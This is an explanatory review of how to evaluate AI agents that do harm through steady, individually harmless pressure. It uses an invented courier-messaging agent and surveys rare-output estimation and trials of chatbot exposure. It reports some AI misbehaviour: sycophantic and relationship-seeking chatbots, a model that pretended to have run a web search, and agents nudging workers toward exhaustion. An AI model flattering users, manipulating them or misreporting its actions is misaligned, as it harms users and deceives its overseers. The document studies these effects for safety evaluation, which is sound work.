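# Evaluating AI agents that do harm by steady pressure rather than by single acts

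## What is a harm with no single harmful act, and why do tests miss it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or a firm over many steps, such as sending messages, booking appointments and changing schedules. Developers test agents before release, commonly by giving the model a prompt and having a person or a second model grade the reply. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, cite reviews of published safety tests in which most tests grade single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Some tests run over several turns, but most of these are built around a user with malicious aims. Grading single replies works for a harm contained in one reply, such as instructions for a poison or a leaked password, but works poorly for a harm that builds up over thousands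 of replies, none of them objectionable on its own.

Three terms distinguish these cases. A discrete act, such as a punch, is an event with a date and an author that an observer can judge harmful or harmless by itself. A standing condition, such as the hum of a neighbour's ventilation fan every night for two years, is an ongoing harm with no clear start or end and no single incident that contains it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and the responses to them, judged as one thing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also counts as part of a trajectory the timing and context of each exchange, the ways the system adapts, and the changes in the people or institutions involved. A chat log therefore records only part of a trajectory, because it leaves out how the user understood the advice, whom else the user asked, and what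 was happening in the user's life.

### The courier agent

In an invented example, a delivery company runs an agent that sends messages to its 10,000 couriers. Each courier gets 12 messages a shift and works 250 shifts a year, which makes 3,000 messages a year per courier and 30 million across the company. In every message, the agent urges the courier to take one more job, such as an order two streets away, if they have time. Every message is polite, true and lawful, yet the share of couriers who suffer exhaustion in a given quarter rises from 10% to 12%.

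Dose is how strong the influence is each time. Here it is low, because each message is a suggestion that a courier can ignore. Exposure is how often and for how long a person receives the influence, and here it is high. The company can change one without changing the other. It could halve the exposure by sending six messages a shift instead of twelve, or raise the dose by attaching a bonus to each of the twelve.

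The baseline is the rate of the harmful outcome that would occur without the agent. In the example it is assumed to be 10%. A real company could not just take it from last year's records, because demand, weather and pay also change from year to year. Without a baseline, the company can't tell whether 1,200 exhausted couriers in a quarter is unusual. If it expected 1,000, there were 200 extra cases. The agent sends 7.5 million messages in that quarter, so there is one extra case for every 37,500 messages, which is too small an effect for even a careful reviewer to find by reading a message.

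European legislators have begun to write rules that fit this pattern. The European Union's Platform Work Directive forbids digital labour platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers". The same article also covers other automated systems that support decisions affecting those workers. Because the ban applies to how a system is used, a court could in principle rule against the courier agent without finding fault with any single message, though the article leaves open how much pressure is undue. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three of the 27 that had adopted the necessary laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

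The EU's AI Act addresses the same difficulty in its ban on manipulative and exploitative systems. In the European Commission's published text, *Recital 29* of the preamble includes harms "accumulated over time" among those that can justify the ban. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. But the recital exempts common commercial practices that comply with the law, and a truthful offer of work looks much like one of those.

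### How small influences become a harm

Small influences can simply add up. Suppose a courier accepts one message in twelve, which adds one 20-minute job to each shift. Over 250 shifts, the courier spends about 83 hours, or two working weeks, riding instead of resting. If harm grows in proportion to those hours, the order of the messages makes no difference, and halving their number roughly halves the harm.

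Together, the messages can also push a courier past a threshold. The body can recover overnight from a certain amount of extra work, but beyond that amount fatigue carries over from one shift to the next. The message that pushes a courier past the threshold may be word for word the same as the hundred before it, so even an investigator who identified it would find nothing to object to. Short studies can miss this kind of harm. A four-week trial, a length that researchers have used for chatbots, could end before anyone reached the threshold. Thresholds also make the effects of remedies hard to predict, since a modest cut in messages might bring most couriers back below the threshold or might change nothing.

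Each influence may also change the person so that the next one works better. A courier who has said yes to the extra job for a month may come to treat it as part of the shift and feel awkward about refusing. If every message made the next one 0.1% more effective, the last of a year's 3,000 messages would work about twenty times as well as the first. No real effect would grow like that for long, and messages could easily become less effective instead, since people also learn to ignore reminders. But because small changes can compound, the effect of the first week's messages is a poor guide to the effect of the fiftieth week's.

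Li and colleagues mean this last possibility when they write that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. A request for personal information can be more persuasive once trust has developed, and details that a user shared for separate tasks can reveal more in combination. The same actions may have different consequences in a different order, and a later reply can repair what an earlier one did. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version they call affective self-alienation, in which long use of a system reshapes someone's emotional responses until the new responses feel like the person's own. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often this happens. If it does happen, asking users whether the system has harmed them becomes a less reliable way to detect harm.

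The right remedy for the couriers depends on which of these processes is causing the harm. If each message adds to the harm, a cap on messages per shift would help. If the harm begins only past a threshold, rest days might help more. If the messages have changed what couriers expect of themselves, switching the agent off would not restore their old habits at once.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

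*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses slow-building harm on a far larger scale than a delivery company. Its subject is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Most of the literature describes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human ability, pursues a goal that nobody would endorse on reflection, gathers resources for it, and overwhelms every defence within a short time. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken societies' ability to absorb shocks, until an event that a more resilient society would have survived triggers irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but whose combined effect may be irreversible.

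In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence causes the catastrophe. It can reach every part of the economy and the state, and the catastrophe accelerates in one direction. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems damage particular clusters, and the damage spreads through their links to other clusters. Resilience declines slowly, with partial recoveries.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. By then, manipulation, weak digital security, surveillance, distrust, mass unemployment and rights violations have badly weakened institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off market crashes, unrest and war.

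Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before, so a social collapse is not an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were far less interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis now becomes a global one. This shows that crises spread fast, but it gives less reason to think that recovery would be impossible, which is what the objection disputes. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real but a model that ignores it is worse, and calls for monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. The paper leaves the setting of those thresholds to other work, and until that work is done, much of the objection remains unanswered.

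In both the couriers' case and this account, an observer who examines the contributions one at a time will underrate them all. Much of the 2040 scenario also consists of standing conditions, such as pervasive surveillance and mass unemployment, but it includes discrete acts as well. A hacked refrigerator network or a forged video has a date and an author, so it could be recorded in an incident log. Kasirzadeh's path also ends in a trigger that everyone would notice. The courier agent does nothing that such a log would record, and its harm can continue at 12% a quarter for years without a trigger.

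### When bad outputs are rare

Output tests can fail in two ways. More testing can fix only one of them, which occurs when bad outputs exist but are rare.

Suppose the delivery company samples 3,000 of the agent's messages and its graders find nothing wrong with any of them. If the true rate of bad messages is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance that *n* samples all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate. This is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of medical studies, recommends it for trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect. For 3,000 clean messages, the upper bound on the rate of bad messages is 0.1%.

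At a rate of 0.1%, a courier who receives 3,000 messages a year has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of getting at least one bad one. This matches the test's 95% confidence level because the test also covered 3,000 messages. Across the company, the agent would send about 30,000 bad messages a year, a rate still consistent with the test finding none.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an overview for drug-safety staff, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 sampled messages went to newly hired couriers, the bound for new couriers is 1%, ten times the bound for the full sample. The calculation also assumes that the samples resemble real use and that the graders recognise bad messages.

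More samples tighten the bound, and research on rare outputs has reduced the work this takes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a model may answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, then measured how the highest of those probabilities grew with the number of queries. From that growth they forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the tested volume.

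Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, repeatedly put 313 harmful requests, without any trick wording, to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Across the five models, the share of requests answered harmfully rose 6- to 60-fold.

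Sampling ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a faster method. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the original and unsafe models. The estimate is the average of (*p*/*q*) × *h*, where *h* is 1 if a judge marks the answer harmful and 0 if not. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

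Developers can also sample from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. At that rate, a courier's yearly chance of a bad message would fall from 95% to about 9%.

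The method has clear limits. For one deceptive habit, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search, the forecast for one release was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. But these are shortfalls in sampling and realism, and they propose remedies, such as sampling more heavily where failures are likelier and correcting for the bias.

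### When no output is bad

None of this progress helps detect the harm done by the courier agent. Every message it can send is polite, true and lawful, so *h* is 0 for every message in the formula that Angell and colleagues use, and the quantity they would estimate is also zero. That estimate would be correct, but it would not account for the 200 extra couriers who are exhausted each quarter.

The table compares the two failures. In the third column, some messages are bad, at the highest rate consistent with a clean test. In the last column, no single message is bad, and the harm comes from the pattern of messages.

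| Clean messages in the test | Upper bound on the rate of bad messages | Chance that a courier gets at least one bad message a year, at that bound | Extra exhausted couriers per quarter if no message is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26% | 200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3% | 200 |
| 30 million (a full year's messages) | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 200 |

A similar distinction applies in medicine. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Enrolling more patients addresses only the first question. If the researchers never asked about sleep, a trial of a million people will record no insomnia. An output test of the courier agent misses the harm for the same reason, because it examines messages and the harm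 is in the couriers.

Longer tests solve part of the problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models with a high rate of safe first replies became progressively less safe as a hostile conversation went on, sometimes even while the user's messages grew milder. A single-turn test would miss that decline. But each failed reply was still bad on its own, so a grader could mark it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this emergent kind of harm, which appears only after several turns, from a compositional kind, in which each reply looks benign and the harm comes from repetition. Testing for compositional harm therefore requires a grader who judges the whole sequence of replies.

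Even judging the whole sequence may not be enough, for a reason that Ibrahim and colleagues discuss separately. Output tests measure what a model does, but the harm is an effect on people. A grader can establish that a reply contains manipulative language without learning whether it influenced anyone. In the courier case, the grader could read all 3,000 of a courier's messages in order and notice the repetition, but still not know whether the courier was tired. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds the related criticism that audits tend to assume evaluators can specify a harm in advance, outside real interaction, and that the harm then stays the same. That assumption is harder to defend when a system adapts to each user.

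The simulation at OpenAI shows how a very good test of outputs can miss this kind of harm. Each of its graders labelled only the final reply in a conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, and found no meaningful improvement in their estimate of how often bad replies occur. That result is not evidence about harm that occurs without bad replies.

Training has a similar gap. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that developers commonly train models on the judgements of raters who compare single responses, which rewards whatever pleases at the next turn. Regret, entrenched beliefs and overreliance appear later and seldom reach the training data. A model can thus look well aligned under common tests and still do harm through repeated small nudges. They argue for a different training objective and rely on other people's studies for evidence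 of the harm, so the paper is better support for the mechanism than for any estimate of its scale.

### Trajectory neglect

In October 2026, Li, Jiang and Liu named this pattern "trajectory neglect", which they say occurs when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents, and so underrates harms that develop from a history of use. They argue that it is a mistake to conclude that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody has found an unacceptable response in the sample. This is still a mistake, they add, when the sample contains several turns of conversation but the graders label only the last answer. They do not rank slow harms above catastrophic ones.

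Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harm is hard to see. One is that it is less noticeable and harder to observe than a single harmful act. A dangerous answer can be captured in a screenshot and reproduced by a colleague, but a gradual loss of confidence or a growing reliance on an assistant may leave nothing similar to show. A courier who wanted to complain would have to quote a message, and any single message would make the complaint look foolish. Incident reporting laws built around events with a specific date would create the same problem. Li and colleagues therefore want users to be able to report a sequence without having to pick out one offending sentence.

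The second reason tests miss this kind of harm is that its cause is hard to establish. People bring their own needs and troubles to a system, and these affect both how they use it and how they fare. Someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of the assistant, or using it because they are isolated, or both. Among the couriers, those who most need money will accept the most extra jobs, and they may also be the ones with second jobs and poor sleep. Accepting extra jobs would then correlate with exhaustion even if the messages caused neither. When the quarter ends, the 200 extra cases look the same as the 1,000 that would have occurred anyway.

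The remaining reason is that effects on people are harder to measure than outputs. An output test has a fixed target and a scoring rule that others can repeat, whereas researchers studying people must decide which outcome to measure, for how long, against what baseline, and how large a change matters. Averages can also mislead. A rise of two percentage points across all couriers could be a rise of ten points among one fifth of them and no change among the rest, which would need a different remedy. Yet a company that searches through enough subgroups will find an alarming one by chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but insist that such difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent.

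The core of Li and colleagues' thesis, that a claim about sustained use requires evidence about sustained use, seems secure. Their wider claim, that safety work as a whole pays too little attention to slow harm, rests on argument and an analogy with social media, not on a measurement of how attention is divided. They present the analogy as a source of mechanisms to investigate, not as proof that repeated AI use does damage. In response to the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products, they propose requiring less evidence for a tool that does one isolated task than for a persistent personal adviser. That seems reasonable for companion chatbots, but it is less clear where the courier agent would fall, because each message is about as narrow a task as an agent can have.

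Their most useful warning is that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. Advice is supposed to change what people believe or do, and an assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues cite studies of AI companions that found momentary reductions in loneliness. An evaluator therefore has to name an adverse outcome before examining how it relates to the system. Naming it first also reduces the risk of a false positive. An evaluator who measures twenty unrelated outcomes and then picks the worst has a 64% chance of finding an apparent effect at the usual 5% significance level, even if the system affects none of them.

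Suppose the delivery company reports that couriers accept more extra jobs than they did before the agent arrived. Many couriers may welcome the income. The increase becomes part of a case against the agent only when someone has specified exhaustion as the outcome, said how to measure it and over what period, and compared the result with the 10% that would have occurred without the messages.

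## Does weeks of exposure to AI systems harm people?

Since early 2025, several research groups have published studies in which people talked to an AI system for days or weeks. These studies measured effects on the people instead of grading the replies, so they can, in principle, find a harm that no single reply contains. So far they suggest that repeated use changes how attached people feel to an AI system and, in some trials, how lonely they feel or how much they enjoy other people's company. Most of these changes are small, and the studies have found almost no change in broader measures of mental health. They tested chatbots, not agents like the one that messages the couriers.

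How well a study can show whether AI exposure causes harm depends on whether researchers or participants chose the exposure. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the treatment. In a correlational study, people choose how much to use a system, and whatever led them to that choice may also explain how they fare. A single study can include both kinds of comparison.

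### Setting the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences or showing a personal interest in the user.

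They set the dose of this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. If *h* is the model's own list at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the researchers replace *h* with

*h* + λ*v*

and let the model carry on from there. The multiplier λ sets the strength. To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and one reserved. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as it normally would.

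The researchers steered the model with a vector instead of using a simpler written instruction to "be friendly", because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people found the model more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right, so some of the effects attributed to friendliness may be due to sycophancy.

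### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared people who used relationship-seeking models (positive λ) with people who used reserved ones (negative λ). After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the reserved ones. They did not find the relationship-seeking models clearly more helpful at any stage.

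Attachment moved the other way. People with relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher on separation distress, the sadness they felt when the week's conversations ended. Distress rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and rose faster with the friendlier models. Most of the increase, though, came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the model, but those with relationship-seeking models still finished about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

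Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the friendliness seems to have put people off. A developer who turned the friendliness down from its highest setting could therefore make users more attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, closer to the peak than to either end.

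None of this showed up in people's health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into an emotional health score and a social health score. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Because the trial was large, these results make an average effect of even a tenth of a standard deviation over four weeks unlikely.

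The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and those who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct damage but made people miss a benefit they could have had elsewhere. The comparison with the single-session group is weaker evidence, because they recruited that group separately instead of randomly assigning people to have one conversation or twenty.

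An average can also hide people who fare badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their distress at parting from it rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern the researchers regard as a signal of dependency. They expressed the effect of friendliness as a number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in rates between the exposed and the unexposed. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters, compared with those who had a reserved model and discussed policy, the number was 11. (For the couriers it would be 1/(0.12 − 0.10), or 50.)

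That figure calls for caution because the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose distress rose slightly counted the same as one whose distress rose sharply. The distress score came from one question, and no clinician assessed the participants. Many people miss a friend or a television series without coming to harm. Kirk and colleagues have good evidence that a month of exposure changes what people want from AI. Their health measures did not show that this change goes on to harm anyone, but a four-week trial may be too short to reveal such harm.

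### The missing comparison group

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open). Across all nine conditions, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, a holiday or a change of season could explain both results.

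People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on it. This result is only correlational, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose month went badly for other reasons could have both talked more and felt lonelier. The comparison between voice and text could also be biased, even though it was randomised. For a given amount of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time spent talking means the groups being compared are no longer similar by chance alone.

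Studies in this area often lack a non-AI control. The psychology paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes this gap in both of the studies it presents as the strongest evidence that companions replace human company.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not at the end of the trial. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users had continued, compared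 with 62% of the word-game players. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming, at least for people paid to try one in a study.

The null results on loneliness and social health are much weaker evidence than those of Kirk and colleagues, because only 155 people finished. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial could therefore have missed an effect four times larger than any that Kirk and colleagues' intervals allow.

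The evidence on exposure lasting many months is correlational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who engaged heavily at the start tended to still do so at the end, when heavy engagement was associated with less time with other people in person and lower reported well-being. The indirect associations between early use and later well-being were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the direct association was not significant. Because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, the data are also consistent with unhappy people withdrawing from company and turning to a chatbot.

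Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections cannot account for reasons for leaving that nobody measured.

### Flattery, advice and going without AI

More recent trials have tested narrower questions with better comparison groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Afterward, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social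 lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, and the narrowing of this gap statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction.

The result resembles the harm in the courier example, because a grader could read every supportive reply without learning that the user's friends now seemed less satisfying. The result is also modest. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though a preregistered one, and three of the four main outcomes showed no effect: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. The fourth, the preference for advice from people over advice from AI, shrank by about a third of a point. Because the comparison was with a neutral AI, the result concerns a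 style of reply, not AI use in general.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that participants were asked two weeks later, and that the rate was still 60% when the problem was severe and the stakes were high. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being. The trial suggests that an agent can change what people do without applying much pressure, but it is not evidence of harm.

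Some trials have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students assigned to an AI well-being app called Flourish did slightly better on loneliness and belonging over six weeks than a comparison group. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 new university students, in which two weeks of chatting with a supportive AI "friend" did no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, whereas texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced it. Whether a chatbot looks helpful depends partly on what people would otherwise have done with the time.

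In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, and those participants saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

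This trial is relevant to steady, unobjectionable influence because 84% of the participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had instead asked relatives for recipes or thought through work problems with colleagues. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the cause, ChatGPT's answers could all have been good, and participants lost out because they missed conversations with other people.

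Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third of that size. Estimates that fall so far below what a trial was designed to detect are more likely than usual to be too high, although surveying the same people repeatedly made this one somewhat more precise. Drop-out was 14% in the fourteen-day group and 26% in the one-day group, which could have biased the comparison. Participants also knew what they had given up, and the longer abstainers stood to earn $80 for it, which may also have affected their answers.

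### What the trials teach about design

A trial of steady pressure should randomly assign people to repeated or single exposure. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The study randomised whether the chatbot had information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had this information. But everyone had the same five sessions, so the finding about exposure comes from comparing people before and after, not from random assignment. A stronger design would randomly assign people from one pool to either one session or twenty, and question them all on the same final day.

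Earlier AI use complicates the comparison between a single session and weeks of exposure. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 110 users of AI companions through four weekly sessions with a plain chatbot. By the third week, their views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. The study did not test for harm, but it suggests that earlier exposure affects how people respond to a new system, so a single session with people who already use AI rarely measures the effect of first exposure.

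Researchers need to measure the change from week to week as well as the level. If Kirk and colleagues had run their trial for only one day, they would have found a very engaging chatbot and no growth in distress. Over a month, they found that participants' attraction to the chatbot faded while their attachment to it grew. At the rate they measured, the remaining 4-point advantage in engagement would disappear after about eleven more conversations, though the trend may not stay linear beyond the data.

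Researchers can also test for harm by withdrawing the agent, though this is informative mainly when exhaustion changes. Suppose the delivery company switches its agent off in some depots. If exhaustion falls there and not elsewhere, that is strong evidence that the agent was contributing to it. If exhaustion stays the same, the messages may have been harmless, or they may have changed the couriers' habits in a way that lasts after the messages stop. Researchers should also keep measuring after the trial ends. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, but only at the follow-up two weeks later.

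People can feel competent without being skilled, and none of these trials reports a direct test of whether people lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI. A direct test would have to measure how well people perform without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with a group who kept doing the work themselves. Measuring only performance with AI would hide any loss of skill.

Finally, researchers should check whether effects differ between subgroups, but should name those subgroups in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to test whether sycophancy had more effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI, and found no sign that it did. Guingrich and Graziano also found no larger social effect among psychologically vulnerable Replika users, although their study included only 31 of them. Zhao and colleagues tested two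 features of past ChatGPT use, and found that loneliness fell further in people who had held an account for longer, but not in people who used it more each day. Because only one of these two tests was positive, the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### How many couriers would a trial need?

Suppose the delivery company decides to run a trial in which half of its couriers receive the agent's messages and half do not. It wants an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a rise in quarterly exhaustion from 10% to 12%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

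*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.1956 and the divisor is 0.0004, which gives about 3,840 couriers per group. The company has 10,000, so it could run this trial.

But couriers at the same depot compete for the same jobs. If the messages lead half of them to take more work, less is left for the other half, and the comparison group is no longer unaffected. The company would do better to assign whole depots. Couriers at one depot also share a manager, a district and the weather, so their outcomes resemble one another, and fifty of them provide less information than fifty unrelated people. The sample must grow by a factor of

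1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of couriers per depot and ρ, the intra-depot correlation, is the share of the variation in exhaustion that lies between depots. With depots of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The trial now needs about 7,600 couriers per group, or 15,200 in all, and the company does not have them.

If the company ran the trial with all 10,000 couriers, it would have about a 62% chance of detecting a harm that exhausts 200 extra people across the company every quarter. A null result from even this trial, the largest the company could run in a quarter, would therefore be weak evidence that the messages are safe. The company could improve its chances of detecting the harm by following the couriers for longer, scoring exhaustion on a scale instead of recording a yes or no, or running the trial jointly with a competitor.

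Knowing which couriers to study would help more. Suppose the whole rise in exhaustion comes from the newly hired. They make up one fifth of the couriers, ten at each depot, and their exhaustion rises from 10% to 20%.

| Couriers in the trial | Rates compared | Unit assigned by chance | Couriers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% and 12% | Individual | 3,840 |
| All | 10% and 12% | Depot | 7,600 |
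| Newly hired only | 10% and 20% | Individual | 200 |
| Newly hired only | 10% and 20% | Depot | 230 |

A trial of new hires could therefore be about thirty times smaller, provided the company has a good reason to single them out beforehand. If it instead tested five separate groups after the fact, it would have a 23% chance of finding harm in at least one of them even if the messages harmed nobody.

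### From chatbots to agents

The exposure in all these trials was light compared with what a working agent can deliver. The full course in Kirk and colleagues' trial was twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total, whereas the courier agent sends messages all year. No randomised trial here exposed people to AI for longer than about six weeks, so none can rule out a threshold for harm that people reach only after several months.

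Drop-out matters more when the harm itself makes people leave. Kirk and colleagues lost only 9% of their participants, but the entire effect on the couriers is two percentage points. If the 2% whom the messages had exhausted quit before the end-of-quarter survey, the company would find a rate of about 10% among those who remained and conclude that the messages had no effect. The company would need to track departures as an outcome and try to question the people who left.

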